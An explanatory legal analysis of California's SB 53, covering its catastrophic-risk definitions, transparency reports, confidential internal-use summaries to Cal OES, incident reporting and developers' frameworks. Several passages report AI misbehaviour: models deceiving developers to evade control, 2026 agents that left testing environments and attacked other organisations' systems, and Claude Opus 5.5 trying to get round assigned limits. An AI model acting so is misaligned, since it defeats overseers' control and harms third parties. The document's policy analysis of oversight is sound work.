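# California's SB 53: public transparency reports and confidential catastrophic-risk summaries to Cal OES

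## What does SB 53 require, and of whom?

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) is a state law about the largest AI models and the companies that train them. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in January 2025. The Assembly passed it 59 to 7 and the Senate 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. Its duties have applied since 1 January 2026. Most of them govern what a company must write down about the chance that its models contribute to a catastrophe, and who gets to read it. The company must publish some of these documents on its website and send others in confidence to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES).

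SB 53 was Wiener's second attempt, after Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. SB 1047 would have made the largest developers undergo outside safety audits, build a "kill switch" and face clearer legal liability for harm (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). SB 53 does none of this. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for legislators, *SB 53* (2025), calls the approach "very light-touch" and notes that the bill sets no specific standards for the disclosures. A developer has to explain whether and how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. A company therefore doesn't violate SB 53 just by having weak safeguards, provided it describes them honestly and follows its own published rules.

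*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, explains the thinking behind this. AI companies hold much of the relevant expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and public bodies then check the claims. SB 53 itself gives public bodies few means of checking. It does not authorise any agency to inspect a model or order an audit, and before the final vote legislators dropped a planned requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar laws.

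### Which companies the law covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) uses nested definitions to establish what it requires and of whom. The widest is "foundation model", which it defines as an AI model trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. The model behind a general chatbot meets this definition, but a chess engine does not.

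A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification. Suppose a company uses 8 × 10^25 operations for the original run and another 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. Neither stage reaches the threshold alone, but the total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the result is a frontier model. The wording is less clear about whether a company that fine-tunes another developer's open model must add the original developer's operations to its own.

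A frontier developer is a person, which in law includes a company, who has trained a frontier model or begun to train one. The definition counts computing power the developer intends to use, so a company that starts a training run meant to reach the frontier-model threshold is a frontier developer as soon as the run begins, long before it has anything to release.

The heaviest duties apply only to large frontier developers, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, that it controls, or that share an owner with it. All of the group's revenue counts, whether or not it comes from AI, so a laboratory with no sales of its own qualifies if its parent had enough revenue. An independent start-up that first passes $500 million in one year becomes a large frontier developer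 the next year.

Legislators first set the revenue threshold at $100 million and raised it in response to opponents, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. They said they wanted to spare smaller companies behind the frontier, but acknowledged in the act's opening findings that these companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that further legislation may then be necessary. The act also uses a fixed count of operations as a proxy for capability, which will become outdated. The California Department of Technology must therefore review the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after, but it can only send recommendations to the Legislature. An earlier version would have let the Attorney General adjust the scope by regulation.

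### What counts as a catastrophic risk

The term is narrower than it sounds. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model, through the way its developer builds, stores, uses or deploys it, will materially contribute to one very large harm: either more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or property damage and losses above $1 billion. The harm must come from a single incident, and in that incident the model must be doing at least one of these things:

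- giving expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acting without meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft (including theft by false pretense) if a human had done it;
- evading the control of its developer or its user.

Both halves of the test must be met, so a chemical or biological weapon counts only if it comes with the casualties or the billion-dollar loss. CalMatters's paraphrase of the definition wrongly lists such weapons as a separate alternative to the death toll and the loss. The single-incident rule also excludes a thousand separate frauds of $2 million each, although together they cost $2 billion. Expert help to a human weapon-maker counts, but advice to a human hacker does not fit the cyberattack wording, which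 requires the conduct to be the model's own.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risk from information that a model outputs if much the same information is publicly accessible from a source other than a foundation model. It also excludes risk from lawful activity of the federal government, and from harm caused by a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute. Property includes intangible property, but a fall in the value of shares does not count as a loss of property.

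SB 53's definition of "deploy" determines when the public learns anything about a particular model. A company deploys a frontier model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software, unless it does so mainly to have the third party help develop or evaluate the model. A company can therefore give a model to external testers, and let thousands of its own employees work with it for months, without deploying it.

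### The four documents

SB 53 creates four kinds of document, each with its own author, timetable and readers.

| Document | Who owes it | When | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Large frontier developers | Standing duty; review at least once a year; material changes go online with a justification within 30 days | Anyone, on the developer's website |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers; large ones must add summaries of risk assessments | Before or at deployment of a new or substantially modified frontier model | Anyone, on the developer's website |
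| Internal-use summary | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets and gives Cal OES in writing | Cal OES staff with a specific need to know |
| Critical safety incident report | All frontier developers; members of the public may also file | Within 15 days of discovery; within 24 hours, to an appropriate authority, if there is imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | Cal OES, which may pass it to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or state agencies |

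The framework is a large frontier developer's general rulebook. It must describe how the company decides whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, what safeguards it then applies, and how it reviews both before deploying the model or using it extensively inside the company. It must also cover the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters that training adjusts), the response to critical safety incidents, internal governance, and how the company draws on national and international standards and industry practice. It must explain when the company will update the framework and when it considers a model changed enough to need a new transparency report. Finally, it must describe how the company manages risk from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight.

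A company must publish this framework and comply with it, and the Attorney General can seek a penalty if it doesn't. This gives the company a reason to promise little and keep its commitments vague, since vague commitments are hard to break. Ziosi lists the level of detail in frameworks among the design choices that California still has to make at the start of implementation.

When a large frontier developer deploys a model, SB 53 requires it to publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments of that model and of their results. The only assessments it summarizes confidentially for Cal OES are those of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models. Summaries of the law often get this distinction wrong. The opening of Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025), a law firm's note from two days after the signing, says that developers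 transmit "catastrophic risk assessments" to Cal OES, without mentioning internal use. The highlights of another firm's note, ZwillGen's *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025), make the same omission. A reader of either could conclude that the public sees no risk assessments at all. The official digest printed at the head of the act also contains an error, "internet use" for "internal use", though the operative section has the correct wording.

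A company's engineers might start using a model in February, four months before customers get it in June. If the company assesses the catastrophic risk of the engineers' use, it sends a summary to Cal OES. In June it publishes a transparency report with summaries of its assessments of the model. The public could already read the company's general method for handling internal-use risk in its framework, but not what the company found when it applied that method in February. The statute's wording leaves some overlap, because the public report covers assessments made under the framework, which must also address internal use. But the legislature fairly clearly intended to keep internal-use assessments out of public disclosure, since the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists their removal among the late amendments.

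Cal OES is an unusual recipient for such material because it is the state's emergency-management agency, which ordinarily prepares for and coordinates the response to wildfires, earthquakes, floods and other disasters. Its page for the law, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, appears under the heading of the California Cybersecurity Integration Center and links to a secure portal for incident reports and internal-use summaries. Companies post their frameworks and transparency reports online rather than filing them through the portal.

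### Critical safety incidents

The portal's other use is for things that have already gone wrong. The California Legislature defined four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or exfiltration, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
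- a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

A frontier developer of any size must report such an incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the developer finds that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. That authority can be the police or a public safety agency and need not be Cal OES. The initial report need only give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain statement of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The developer may amend it later. Cal OES must review reports from developers and may review reports from the public. From 2027, it must also give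 the Legislature and the Governor a yearly report of anonymised, aggregated information on incidents.

The reporting threshold is so high that thieves could copy a company's most capable model in full and, as long as nobody was hurt, the theft would not by itself be reportable. CalMatters makes a similar point about the 2026 incidents in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic left their testing environments and attacked other organisations' systems. It describes the reporting duty as covering only deaths, injuries and materialised catastrophic risks. This omits deception, the only ground on which a developer may have to report an event that harmed no one. A break-out would qualify on that ground only if the model deceived its own developer to get round the developer's controls and the episode demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk. Two companies could read the same logs and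 disagree about both conditions. A wider reporting duty was still only a recommendation on 18 November 2026, when the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced proposals for stronger rules.

### Enforcement

Only the Attorney General can seek penalties for violations of the reporting duties, and only by bringing a civil action. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million each. A company can be penalized for failing to publish or transmit a required document, failing to report an incident, breaching its own framework, or making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its compliance with the framework. A statement is not a violation if it was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances. Cal OES, which receives the confidential filings, cannot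 impose fines under SB 53.

The penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers must still publish transparency reports, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but SB 53 sets no civil penalty for failing to do so. Remedies under other laws remain available. The penalties are modest for large companies. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million, which is less than 0.2 per cent of the revenue a developer must exceed to count as large. The total penalty could depend heavily on how a court counts violations, which the act does not explain.

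Problems are hard for the Attorney General to detect when the evidence is inside a company, so SB 53 relies partly on employees to report them. It protects staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a violation, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The protection covers reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people within the company. Late amendments removed this protection for contractors. A large frontier developer must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Employees can sue over retaliation themselves, without relying on the Attorney General, and a court may award attorney's fees if they win.

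## What must a developer publish when it releases a model?

The transparency report is the only document SB 53 requires developers to publish about a specific model. Section 22757.12(c) lists seven facts that every frontier developer must include and four summaries that only large frontier developers must add. Several of these items require less than they appear to.

### Seven facts from every frontier developer

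The California Legislature starts with the basics:

1. the developer's website;
2. a mechanism that lets a natural person communicate with the developer;
3. the model's release date;
4. the languages it supports;
5. the modalities of output it supports, such as text, images or sound;
6. its intended uses;
7. any generally applicable restrictions or conditions on its use.

None of these seven items is directly about risk. A smaller frontier developer could fit them all on half a page, and SB 53 doesn't require it to publish anything else about a model that took more than 10^26 operations to train.

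A web form or an email address would presumably satisfy the contact requirement, and the company doesn't have to reply to messages. The fifth item covers only output, so the developer of a model that reads medical scans but answers in text would list only text. Intended uses don't include those the developer foresees but wants to prevent, although a good deal of catastrophic risk would come from them. "Generally applicable" restrictions would include a usage policy that binds every customer, but probably not terms negotiated with a single customer.

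The list does not include training data. An older California law, mentioned in the digest at the start of the act, already requires developers of generative AI to post documentation about their training data.

### Four summaries from large frontier developers

A large frontier developer must also summarise:

8. the assessments of catastrophic risk from the model that it carried out under its frontier AI framework;
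9. the results of those assessments;
10. the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved;
11. other steps it took to fulfil the framework's requirements for this model.

The eighth item is about what the company examined, and the ninth is about what it found. A statement like "we tested whether the model helps novices make biological weapons" covers only the eighth.

A developer must summarise only the assessments it made under its own framework. If the framework doesn't call for a test of autonomous extortion, for example, the company may have no such assessment to summarise, and it can then lawfully leave the subject out of its report. The Attorney General could perhaps challenge a framework that ignored a whole category in the statutory definition of catastrophic risk, but the developer chooses what to assess within each category. A company that promised more testing can therefore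 have to publish a much longer report than a company with an equally dangerous model.

A developer must disclose the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved, but the law does not require any involvement, so "none" is an acceptable answer. The developer also does not have to disclose who paid the evaluators, how long they had access to the model, or whether the developer could edit their conclusions. A careful reader would want to know all of this before giving the evaluators' work much weight.

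The last item is a catch-all that covers safeguards, any review before the decision to release, and any security measures, to the extent that the framework required them for that model.

### When the report is due

A developer must publish the report "before, or concurrently with" deploying the model. It doesn't have to wait between publication and release or file the report with the state first, so the public may have no chance to object before the release.

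Two of the large releases of September 2026 followed this same-day pattern. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) appeared on 3 September and opens by announcing the model's release that day. OpenAI had said in a post before the launch that the card would detail its safety testing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 is dated 22 September, the same day as the launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026).

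In a staged release, a developer must publish its transparency report at the first stage. A company that starts with ten selected customers has already made the model available to third parties for use, so it can't wait for the general launch.

The act is less clear about what happens when a company widens access later. Most cybersecurity tasks that users give Claude Opus 5.5 go to an older model, Opus 4.8, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026), and Anthropic plans to give verified security professionals broader access. OpenAI likewise planned to open Astra's most advanced cybersecurity capabilities first to a group of testers and later to others. Lifting such limits can change what customers can do without changing the model's weights. SB 53 requires a report for a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version"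 of an existing one, so read literally, it would not require a new report in these cases. The restrictions listed under the seventh item of the old report would then be out of date, and the act does not expressly require developers to keep transparency reports current.

### Who decides that a model has changed enough

SB 53 doesn't define "substantially modified." A large frontier developer sets the test in its own framework, so it decides which changes to a model require it to publish. It must then follow that test, because breaching the framework is itself a violation. Smaller frontier developers don't have to write a framework, so they may have no written test.

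In practice, it can be hard to tell whether a release counts as a new or modified model. On 22 September OpenAI added an appendix about GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna to the Astra card, and a week later it added another about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. A product built around an unchanged model is probably neither a new model nor a modified one. Sol and Luna seem more like separate models, and if they are frontier models, the appendix may serve as their transparency report. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers one model released in two configurations with different levels of safeguards. SB 53 does not prevent a developer from covering several releases in one document.

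The subsection requires "a frontier developer" to publish a report when it deploys "a new frontier model", but does not say that the model must be its own. Anthropic also sells Opus 5.5 through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms. Google trains frontier models too, so a very literal reading could require it to report on Opus 5.5. Legislators are unlikely to have meant this, since the risk summaries cover assessments under the developer's own framework.

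### The system-card clause

OpenAI and Anthropic were publishing system cards before SB 53, and the law lets them keep using that format. A developer complies if it publishes the required information as part of a larger document, "including a system card or model card". (A model card is usually a shorter fact sheet of the same kind.) The clause covers only where the information may appear, so a card that omits a required item does not comply.

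The developer doesn't have to call any document a "transparency report", follow the order of the statute, or mark the passages that meet its requirements. Someone checking compliance may have to search a long technical document for the one line on supported languages. The act requires the developer to publish "clearly and conspicuously" on its website but doesn't define either word. A file linked from the launch announcement, as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 card was, would seem to meet this requirement, but an unlinked file on a company server would not. The act also doesn't state how long the report must stay online.

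The case for this clause is fairly strong, because it spares developers from writing a second document with the same contents. But the Legislature's own findings call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", and reporting isn't very standardized when the eleven required items can be scattered through a document of the company's own design. A further paragraph encourages developers, but does not require them, to match or exceed industry best practice in these disclosures.

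### What the law leaves to the developer

SB 53 doesn't require a specific test, set a score that a model must stay below, or set a minimum level of detail. It also doesn't require anyone outside the company to confirm the results before release. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) summarises part of the act as a duty to ensure greater transparency in defining and assessing risk thresholds. That description is fair as long as readers understand that companies set their own thresholds.

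In the card for GPT-6 Astra, for example, OpenAI announced that the model was its first to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for severe risks. At that level, a model with the right tools and access can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. SB 53 attaches no consequence to that level and doesn't forbid the release. Such a threshold has legal force only through the developer's framework, because the company must apply any safeguards the framework promises at that level.

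One reason not to write tests into a statute is that tests become less useful as models improve. In the Astra card, OpenAI dropped two older tests of prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in material that a model reads) because recent models scored so well that the tests no longer distinguished between them. It had earlier introduced harder benchmarks for unsafe requests for much the same reason. If legislators had written a list of tests into SB 53 in September 2025, some of them might well have been useless a year later.

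As a result, readers can't compare much. OpenAI warns in the same card that scores from earlier system cards are generally not directly comparable with the new ones, because its policies, graders and datasets keep changing. If one company's scores aren't comparable over a year, scores from different companies are unlikely to be either. A statute could have addressed this without prescribing any test, for example by requiring each developer to rerun its previous model on the new tests and publish both scores. OpenAI does this voluntarily for several of its evaluations.

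Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) scored SB 53 on a four-level scale against ten principles for governing AI, including safety and accountability. It found only partial or vague alignment and called the regime "foundational but limited". Legislators never undertook to follow the framework these principles come from, so the low scores are weak evidence that the act fails at its own aim. The analysis has a stronger case when it asks whether a regime centred on disclosure deals adequately with catastrophic risk, since a developer can comply in full by reporting honestly that it did little testing.

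### Redactions

A developer may black out parts of a document that it publishes under section 22757.12, which covers the framework as well as the transparency report. The redaction must be necessary for one of these purposes:

- protecting the developer's trade secrets;
- protecting the developer's cybersecurity;
- protecting public safety;
- protecting the national security of the United States;
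- complying with a federal or state law.

Avoiding embarrassment or a lawsuit is not a permitted reason for redaction. But the developer first decides which redactions are necessary, and no agency approves them in advance.

The developer must describe the character of each redaction and justify it in the published version, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. A note might read, "We removed two paragraphs on how testers got past our biological safeguards, because publishing the method would endanger public safety." The developer must also keep the unredacted information for five years. SB 53 doesn't require the company to send it to Cal OES, and it doesn't give anyone a special right to inspect it. The retention rule seems most useful in litigation, where the Attorney General could seek the original text and argue that the redaction was unnecessary.

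The rule's weak point is that a company often has no need to redact. Large developers must publish summaries, which by nature leave things out. Suppose a company runs six tests for help with biological weapons, and the model does alarmingly well on one of them. If the company publishes a full account with that result redacted, it must explain the redaction and keep the original. If it instead writes that "across our tests the model did not cross our threshold", it has redacted nothing, so this rule doesn't require it to explain the omission or keep the underlying results. The sentence could still violate a different provision.

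### False and misleading statements

SB 53 bars every frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and bars large ones from making them about their frameworks as well. The ban also applies outside the transparency report, so an executive's remark in an interview or a line in a launch announcement could violate it.

"Misleading" matters more than "false" here because a company can leave a wrong impression using only true sentences. In the example of the six tests, the sentence about the threshold may be literally accurate, but whether it misleads would depend on how alarming the sixth result was and what a reader would take "across our tests" to mean. "Materially" excludes trivial errors. The statute doesn't define how large an error has to be, so the courts would have to decide.

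The good-faith exception covers a statement only if it was both honestly believed and reasonable. If a safety manager sincerely believes that a model is harmless but hasn't read the test results she was given, her statement may well be unreasonable. If she relied on a test that seemed sound but later turned out to have a hidden fault, the exception should cover her statement.

Errors of this second sort are common. In a change log for the system card of Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic (2026) recorded on 25 June that it had corrected the executive summary's rating of alignment risk, the risk that the model acts against its developer's intentions, from "low" to "very low" to match a later section. The error made the model look more dangerous than Anthropic's detailed assessment did, so deliberate deception is hard to imagine, and the exception seems made for such cases. SB 53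 also does not define "low" or "very low", so a prosecutor would find it hard to prove that a risk was materially higher than "low".

The ban can discourage candour, because the Attorney General has many more sentences to test in a hundred pages about risk than in one. The good-faith exception reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. SB 53 also has no procedure for correcting a transparency report after release. OpenAI keeps a public change log for the Astra card. On 9 September it used the log to stress that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings. On 22 September it corrected scores on HealthBench, a health evaluation, after finding a misconfiguration. The first change concerns the kind of risk the ban covers, but the second almost certainly falls outside the ban because health scores are not statements about catastrophic risk.

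### Claude Opus 5.5 against the eleven items

Anthropic's documents for Claude Opus 5.5 are a good way to test the list on a real release. The contact mechanism, languages and output modalities are one-line facts that require no judgement. The other eight items are compared below with what Anthropic and its evaluators made public.

| Item in SB 53 | What became public about Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|
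| Website | Anthropic's address is on the cover of the card |
| Release date | 22 September 2026 |
| Intended uses | Codebase migrations, software audits, financial analysis, data collection and work across several applications, according to Help Net Security |
| Restrictions | A general Usage Policy; rerouting of most cybersecurity tasks; limits on some biological work, with a verification programme for researchers whom they impede |
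| Risk assessments | Chemical and biological weapons, AI research and development, misalignment, cyberattack |
| Results | Some capability relating to known chemical and biological weapons but not to novel ones; no sustained doubling in the pace of AI development; "low" risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment; no sign of novel offensive cyber capabilities |
| Third-party evaluators | METR and Frontier Design tested the model before release; the card includes METR's summary |
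| Other steps | The same expanded biological safeguards as for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1; a temporarily wider safety margin against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) |

Anthropic ties its risk tests to two documents, its Responsible Scaling Policy and its Frontier Compliance Framework. SB 53 requires a summary only of assessments under the framework.

Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having what it calls CB-1 capabilities, which relate to making existing chemical or biological weapons, but not CB-2 capabilities, which relate to novel ones. Expert-level help with either a known or a new pathogen can meet the weapons part of SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, if the casualties are high enough. Anthropic reported the CB-1 capabilities, applied safeguards and released the model, which SB 53 allows. Readers who want to judge whether the safeguards are good enough have to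 rely on the detail Anthropic chose to give.

The executive summary states its conclusion on misalignment and refers to an August 2026 Risk Report for the basis. This probably satisfies the duty to summarise a result, though readers need the Risk Report to assess it. Help Net Security reports that the model tried to get round its assigned limits, a behaviour relevant to evading control, about 85 per cent less often than Opus 5 or Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic described every attempt as low in severity and self-reported. Readers can't work out from a relative drop how often the model still tries. Under SB 53, a company could publish either the relative figure or the absolute rate as the "result".

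The Opus 5.5 release goes furthest beyond the statute on the tenth item. The sentence "METR and Frontier Design tested the model" might be enough to satisfy that item, but METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gave much more detail in its summary (METR, 2026). Under an unpaid agreement, METR had access through Anthropic's programming interface for 10 business days and tested the model on five tasks. Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR signed off on it. METR asked whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. It did not try to verify Anthropic's compliance with any particular threshold in its policies, and it did not assess the model's alignment.

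These caveats are useful because "external testing" alone would suggest a wider check. Faster AI research counts as a catastrophic risk under SB 53 only if it contributes to one of the listed harms, so METR's evaluation doesn't independently confirm Anthropic's findings on weapons or loss of control. SB 53 would have let Anthropic omit nearly all of this, as long as the omission wasn't misleading.

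Much of the rest of the card is voluntary under SB 53, though other laws or contracts may require some of it. Anthropic reports how Opus 5.5 handles child safety, mental health, election integrity and political even-handedness, and how often it refuses harmless requests. None of these is likely to meet the statute's definition of catastrophic risk. Some of the voluntary findings are unflattering. For example, when Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without its production safeguards, it refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared.

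The cyber results are harder to classify as required or voluntary. If Anthropic's framework calls for testing whether a model could carry out a cyberattack by itself, SB 53 requires a summary of that test. Results on how much the model helps a human attacker are probably voluntary, because the cyber part of the definition of catastrophic risk covers only the model's own conduct. A single test can provide evidence on both questions, and a developer doesn't have to mark which paragraphs the law requires.

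A report that met only the statute's minimum might fill a page or two: the seven facts, a paragraph on each type of risk with its result, the names of the evaluators and a list of safeguards. Companies publish most of the informative material in these cards because of their own policies and competition over reputation, and they could stop without breaching SB 53 unless their frameworks promised it. The Astra card even describes OpenAI's safeguards for using the model internally, including encrypted copies of the model, monitoring that alerts staff who can stop a task, and alignment tests that the model had to pass before wider use within the company. SB 53 requires developers to send their assessments of catastrophic risk from such internal use to Cal OES in confidence.

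## What must a developer tell Cal OES in confidence?

Under section 22757.12(d), a large frontier developer must send Cal OES a summary of "any assessment" it has made of the catastrophic risk from using its frontier models internally. The summary is due every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer sets itself and gives Cal OES in writing. The whole duty is one sentence that contains almost nothing else, so a lot depends on what each developer has promised in its own framework.

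### Why internal use has its own report

A company's staff can use a model for months to write code, run experiments or help train its successor before a release triggers the transparency report. If the company never releases the model, it doesn't have to publish a transparency report on it. Unless there is a serious incident to report, the internal-use summary is then the only document SB 53 requires about that model's risks.

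The risks inside a company are also somewhat different. Criminals can't use a model for a cyberattack if they have no access to it, but a model used inside a company may have access to things that no customer gets, such as the training code or the software that monitors it. In its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, Meta treats chemical, biological and cyber catastrophes as more likely to come from hostile users of models available outside the company. It thinks loss of control may be about equally likely with any type of deployment, including internal.

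Google DeepMind (2025) extended its safety case reviews for a similar reason. These reviews, which are detailed analyses of how it has reduced a model's risks to a manageable level, now also cover large-scale internal deployments of models that are highly capable at machine-learning research. Developers are likely to build such models into their development process, where a model with a hidden fault could pass it on to the models it helps make. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) also links SB 53's rules on internal use to growing concern that advanced systems might evade their developers' safety controls.

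### What the statute leaves open

The phrase "any assessment" covers only assessments that exist. If a company makes none during a quarter, it has nothing to summarise, and SB 53 doesn't require it to tell Cal OES that. When no summary arrives, Cal OES can't tell whether the company made no assessment or made one and failed to report it. Requiring companies to file even when they have nothing to report would solve this and would take little work.

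SB 53 doesn't define "internal use" either. Employees who write code with a model are clearly using it, but it's less clear whether testing a model counts as use. The OpenAI and Anthropic agents that attacked other organisations' systems in 2026 had left testing environments, and a company could argue that it was evaluating such agents rather than using them. A court might well reject this argument, since the Legislature asked for the act to be construed liberally and a model can do the same damage in a test as at work. Giving a model to outside evaluators to test isn't deployment, but it's also unclear whether that counts as internal use.

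The thresholds for computing power and revenue leave further gaps. Engineers may work with a checkpoint, a saved version of a model that is still in training. A checkpoint that has taken 9 × 10^25 operations isn't yet a frontier model, so the developer doesn't have to summarise an assessment of its use, even if the finished model will be a frontier model. A start-up that kept a frontier model entirely to itself might have no sales. Unless its affiliates had enough revenue, it wouldn't have to send Cal OES a summary, however heavily it used the model.

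A developer can replace quarterly reporting with another reasonable schedule without Cal OES's approval. It could promise a summary within two weeks of each assessment, which would usually be faster than every three months. A yearly schedule would be harder to defend, because a company can start using a model, release it and replace it within a year. SB 53 also mentions "written updates, as appropriate", but it is unclear from the grammar whether these are updates to the schedule or to the summaries. If they are updates to the summaries, a developer should write to Cal OES between filings when its conclusions change, though "as appropriate" would still give it considerable discretion to wait.

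The statute sets no template or minimum content for the summary, and subdivision (d) has no list of required items like the one for the public report. A summary would presumably have to include the result of the risk assessment, but a developer could probably leave out the evaluators and the safeguards. The statute also doesn't expressly require the developer to name the model or state how many employees use it. As written, it therefore entitles the public to more kinds of information about a released model than Cal OES gets about an unreleased one.

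SB 53's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk isn't limited to public statements, so it should also cover the confidential summaries. The Attorney General can also seek a penalty of up to $1 million if a large developer fails to transmit a "compliant document". But because the law sets so few requirements for the summaries, it would be hard to prove that a short one violated them.

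The redaction rules, including the duty to keep the full text for five years, apply only to documents a developer publishes. SB 53 has no similar rule for the assessment behind a confidential summary, and it doesn't require the developer to hand over the assessment or answer questions about it.

### The portal

Cal OES takes the summaries through the same secure portal as the incident reports. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page also directs developers there. The department has its own form for public input on the act, but warns people not to include confidential or proprietary information.

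The Cal OES page repeats subdivision (d) word for word and has no template, sample summary or guidance on length. This follows the statute fairly closely, since it specifies what an incident report must include but, for the summaries, only requires Cal OES to set up a confidential way to submit them.

Cal OES could presumably ask about internal use on an electronic form or publish voluntary guidance, but its power to require answers is doubtful. The only regulations that SB 53 expressly lets it adopt concern federal standards for incident reporting, not the content of the summaries.

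### Where the duty to assess comes from

Subdivision (d) covers only assessments that a developer has made, so any duty to make them has to come from the developer's framework. The developer must describe in its framework how it assesses risk from internal use, and must then follow that description.

A company's obligations therefore depend heavily on the exact wording of its framework. If it writes "we will assess every model before more than 100 employees use it", skipping one assessment violates SB 53. If it writes "we may assess models in internal use", it has made no promise it can break. It probably couldn't write that it never assesses internal use, because the duty to describe how it makes these assessments presupposes that it makes them. But an occasional brief check might be enough.

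### What the developers have promised

Meta (2026) announced the second version of its framework on 8 April. In it, the company commits to assessing catastrophic risk from internal use "regularly" and giving the relevant authorities a summary, "as appropriate", in what it calls an internal-use risk report. The report will describe evidence from monitoring and from evaluations based on threats that could arise inside the company. Meta also promises faster updates if it sees an unprecedentedly rapid rise in relevant capabilities, and it makes its Director of Alignment and Risk responsible for the reports. It does not name Cal OES or specify an interval. "As appropriate" also sounds more optional than SB 53 allows, because Meta must send a summary once it has made such an assessment.

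Part of Meta's method could understate the risk from internal use. In its cybersecurity tests, Meta assesses the base model for internal deployments, but adds tools and supporting software for models it offers through its apps or programming interface. Engineers inside a company may give a model many tools, so a test of the base model alone may not show what it can do with them. Elsewhere in the framework, Meta commits to testing models with the tools available in the planned deployment, which would avoid the problem if Meta applies this to internal use.

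OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a narrower scope. The version of 28 May 2026 applies OpenAI's risk assessment process to models deployed externally and "in some cases internally", for the risk that a model circumvents oversight, but doesn't explain which cases. SB 53 requires developers to describe their approach to catastrophic risk from internal use in general, and circumvention of oversight is only one part of that. OpenAI's sentence about internal models doesn't cover an employee using an unreleased model to help design a weapon, for example, although the framework includes security measures against insider threats.

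OpenAI seems to do more in practice than it promises here, since the Astra card describes alignment tests that the model had to pass before wider use within the company. When it published the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI (2026) said that its Preparedness Framework still governs internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements. But OpenAI designates only the Frontier Governance Framework as its SB 53 framework, so the Attorney General would have a weaker case for a penalty if OpenAI broke a promise about internal use that it had made only in the Preparedness Framework. The Frontier Governance Framework doesn't mention the summaries for Cal OES or a schedule for them.

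In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, promises to assess a new model's critical capabilities before the first external deployment. It also checks versions of the model during development, so it should have some evidence earlier, but it doesn't have to do the full assessment before employees start using the model.

If a model reaches Google DeepMind's thresholds for machine-learning research, the company's rules require it to judge the remaining risk acceptable before either external deployment or "high-risk internal deployment". If a model reaches its thresholds for misuse, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, the company makes the corresponding judgement about deployment safeguards only before external deployment. Its security requirements for the model's weights apply in both cases.

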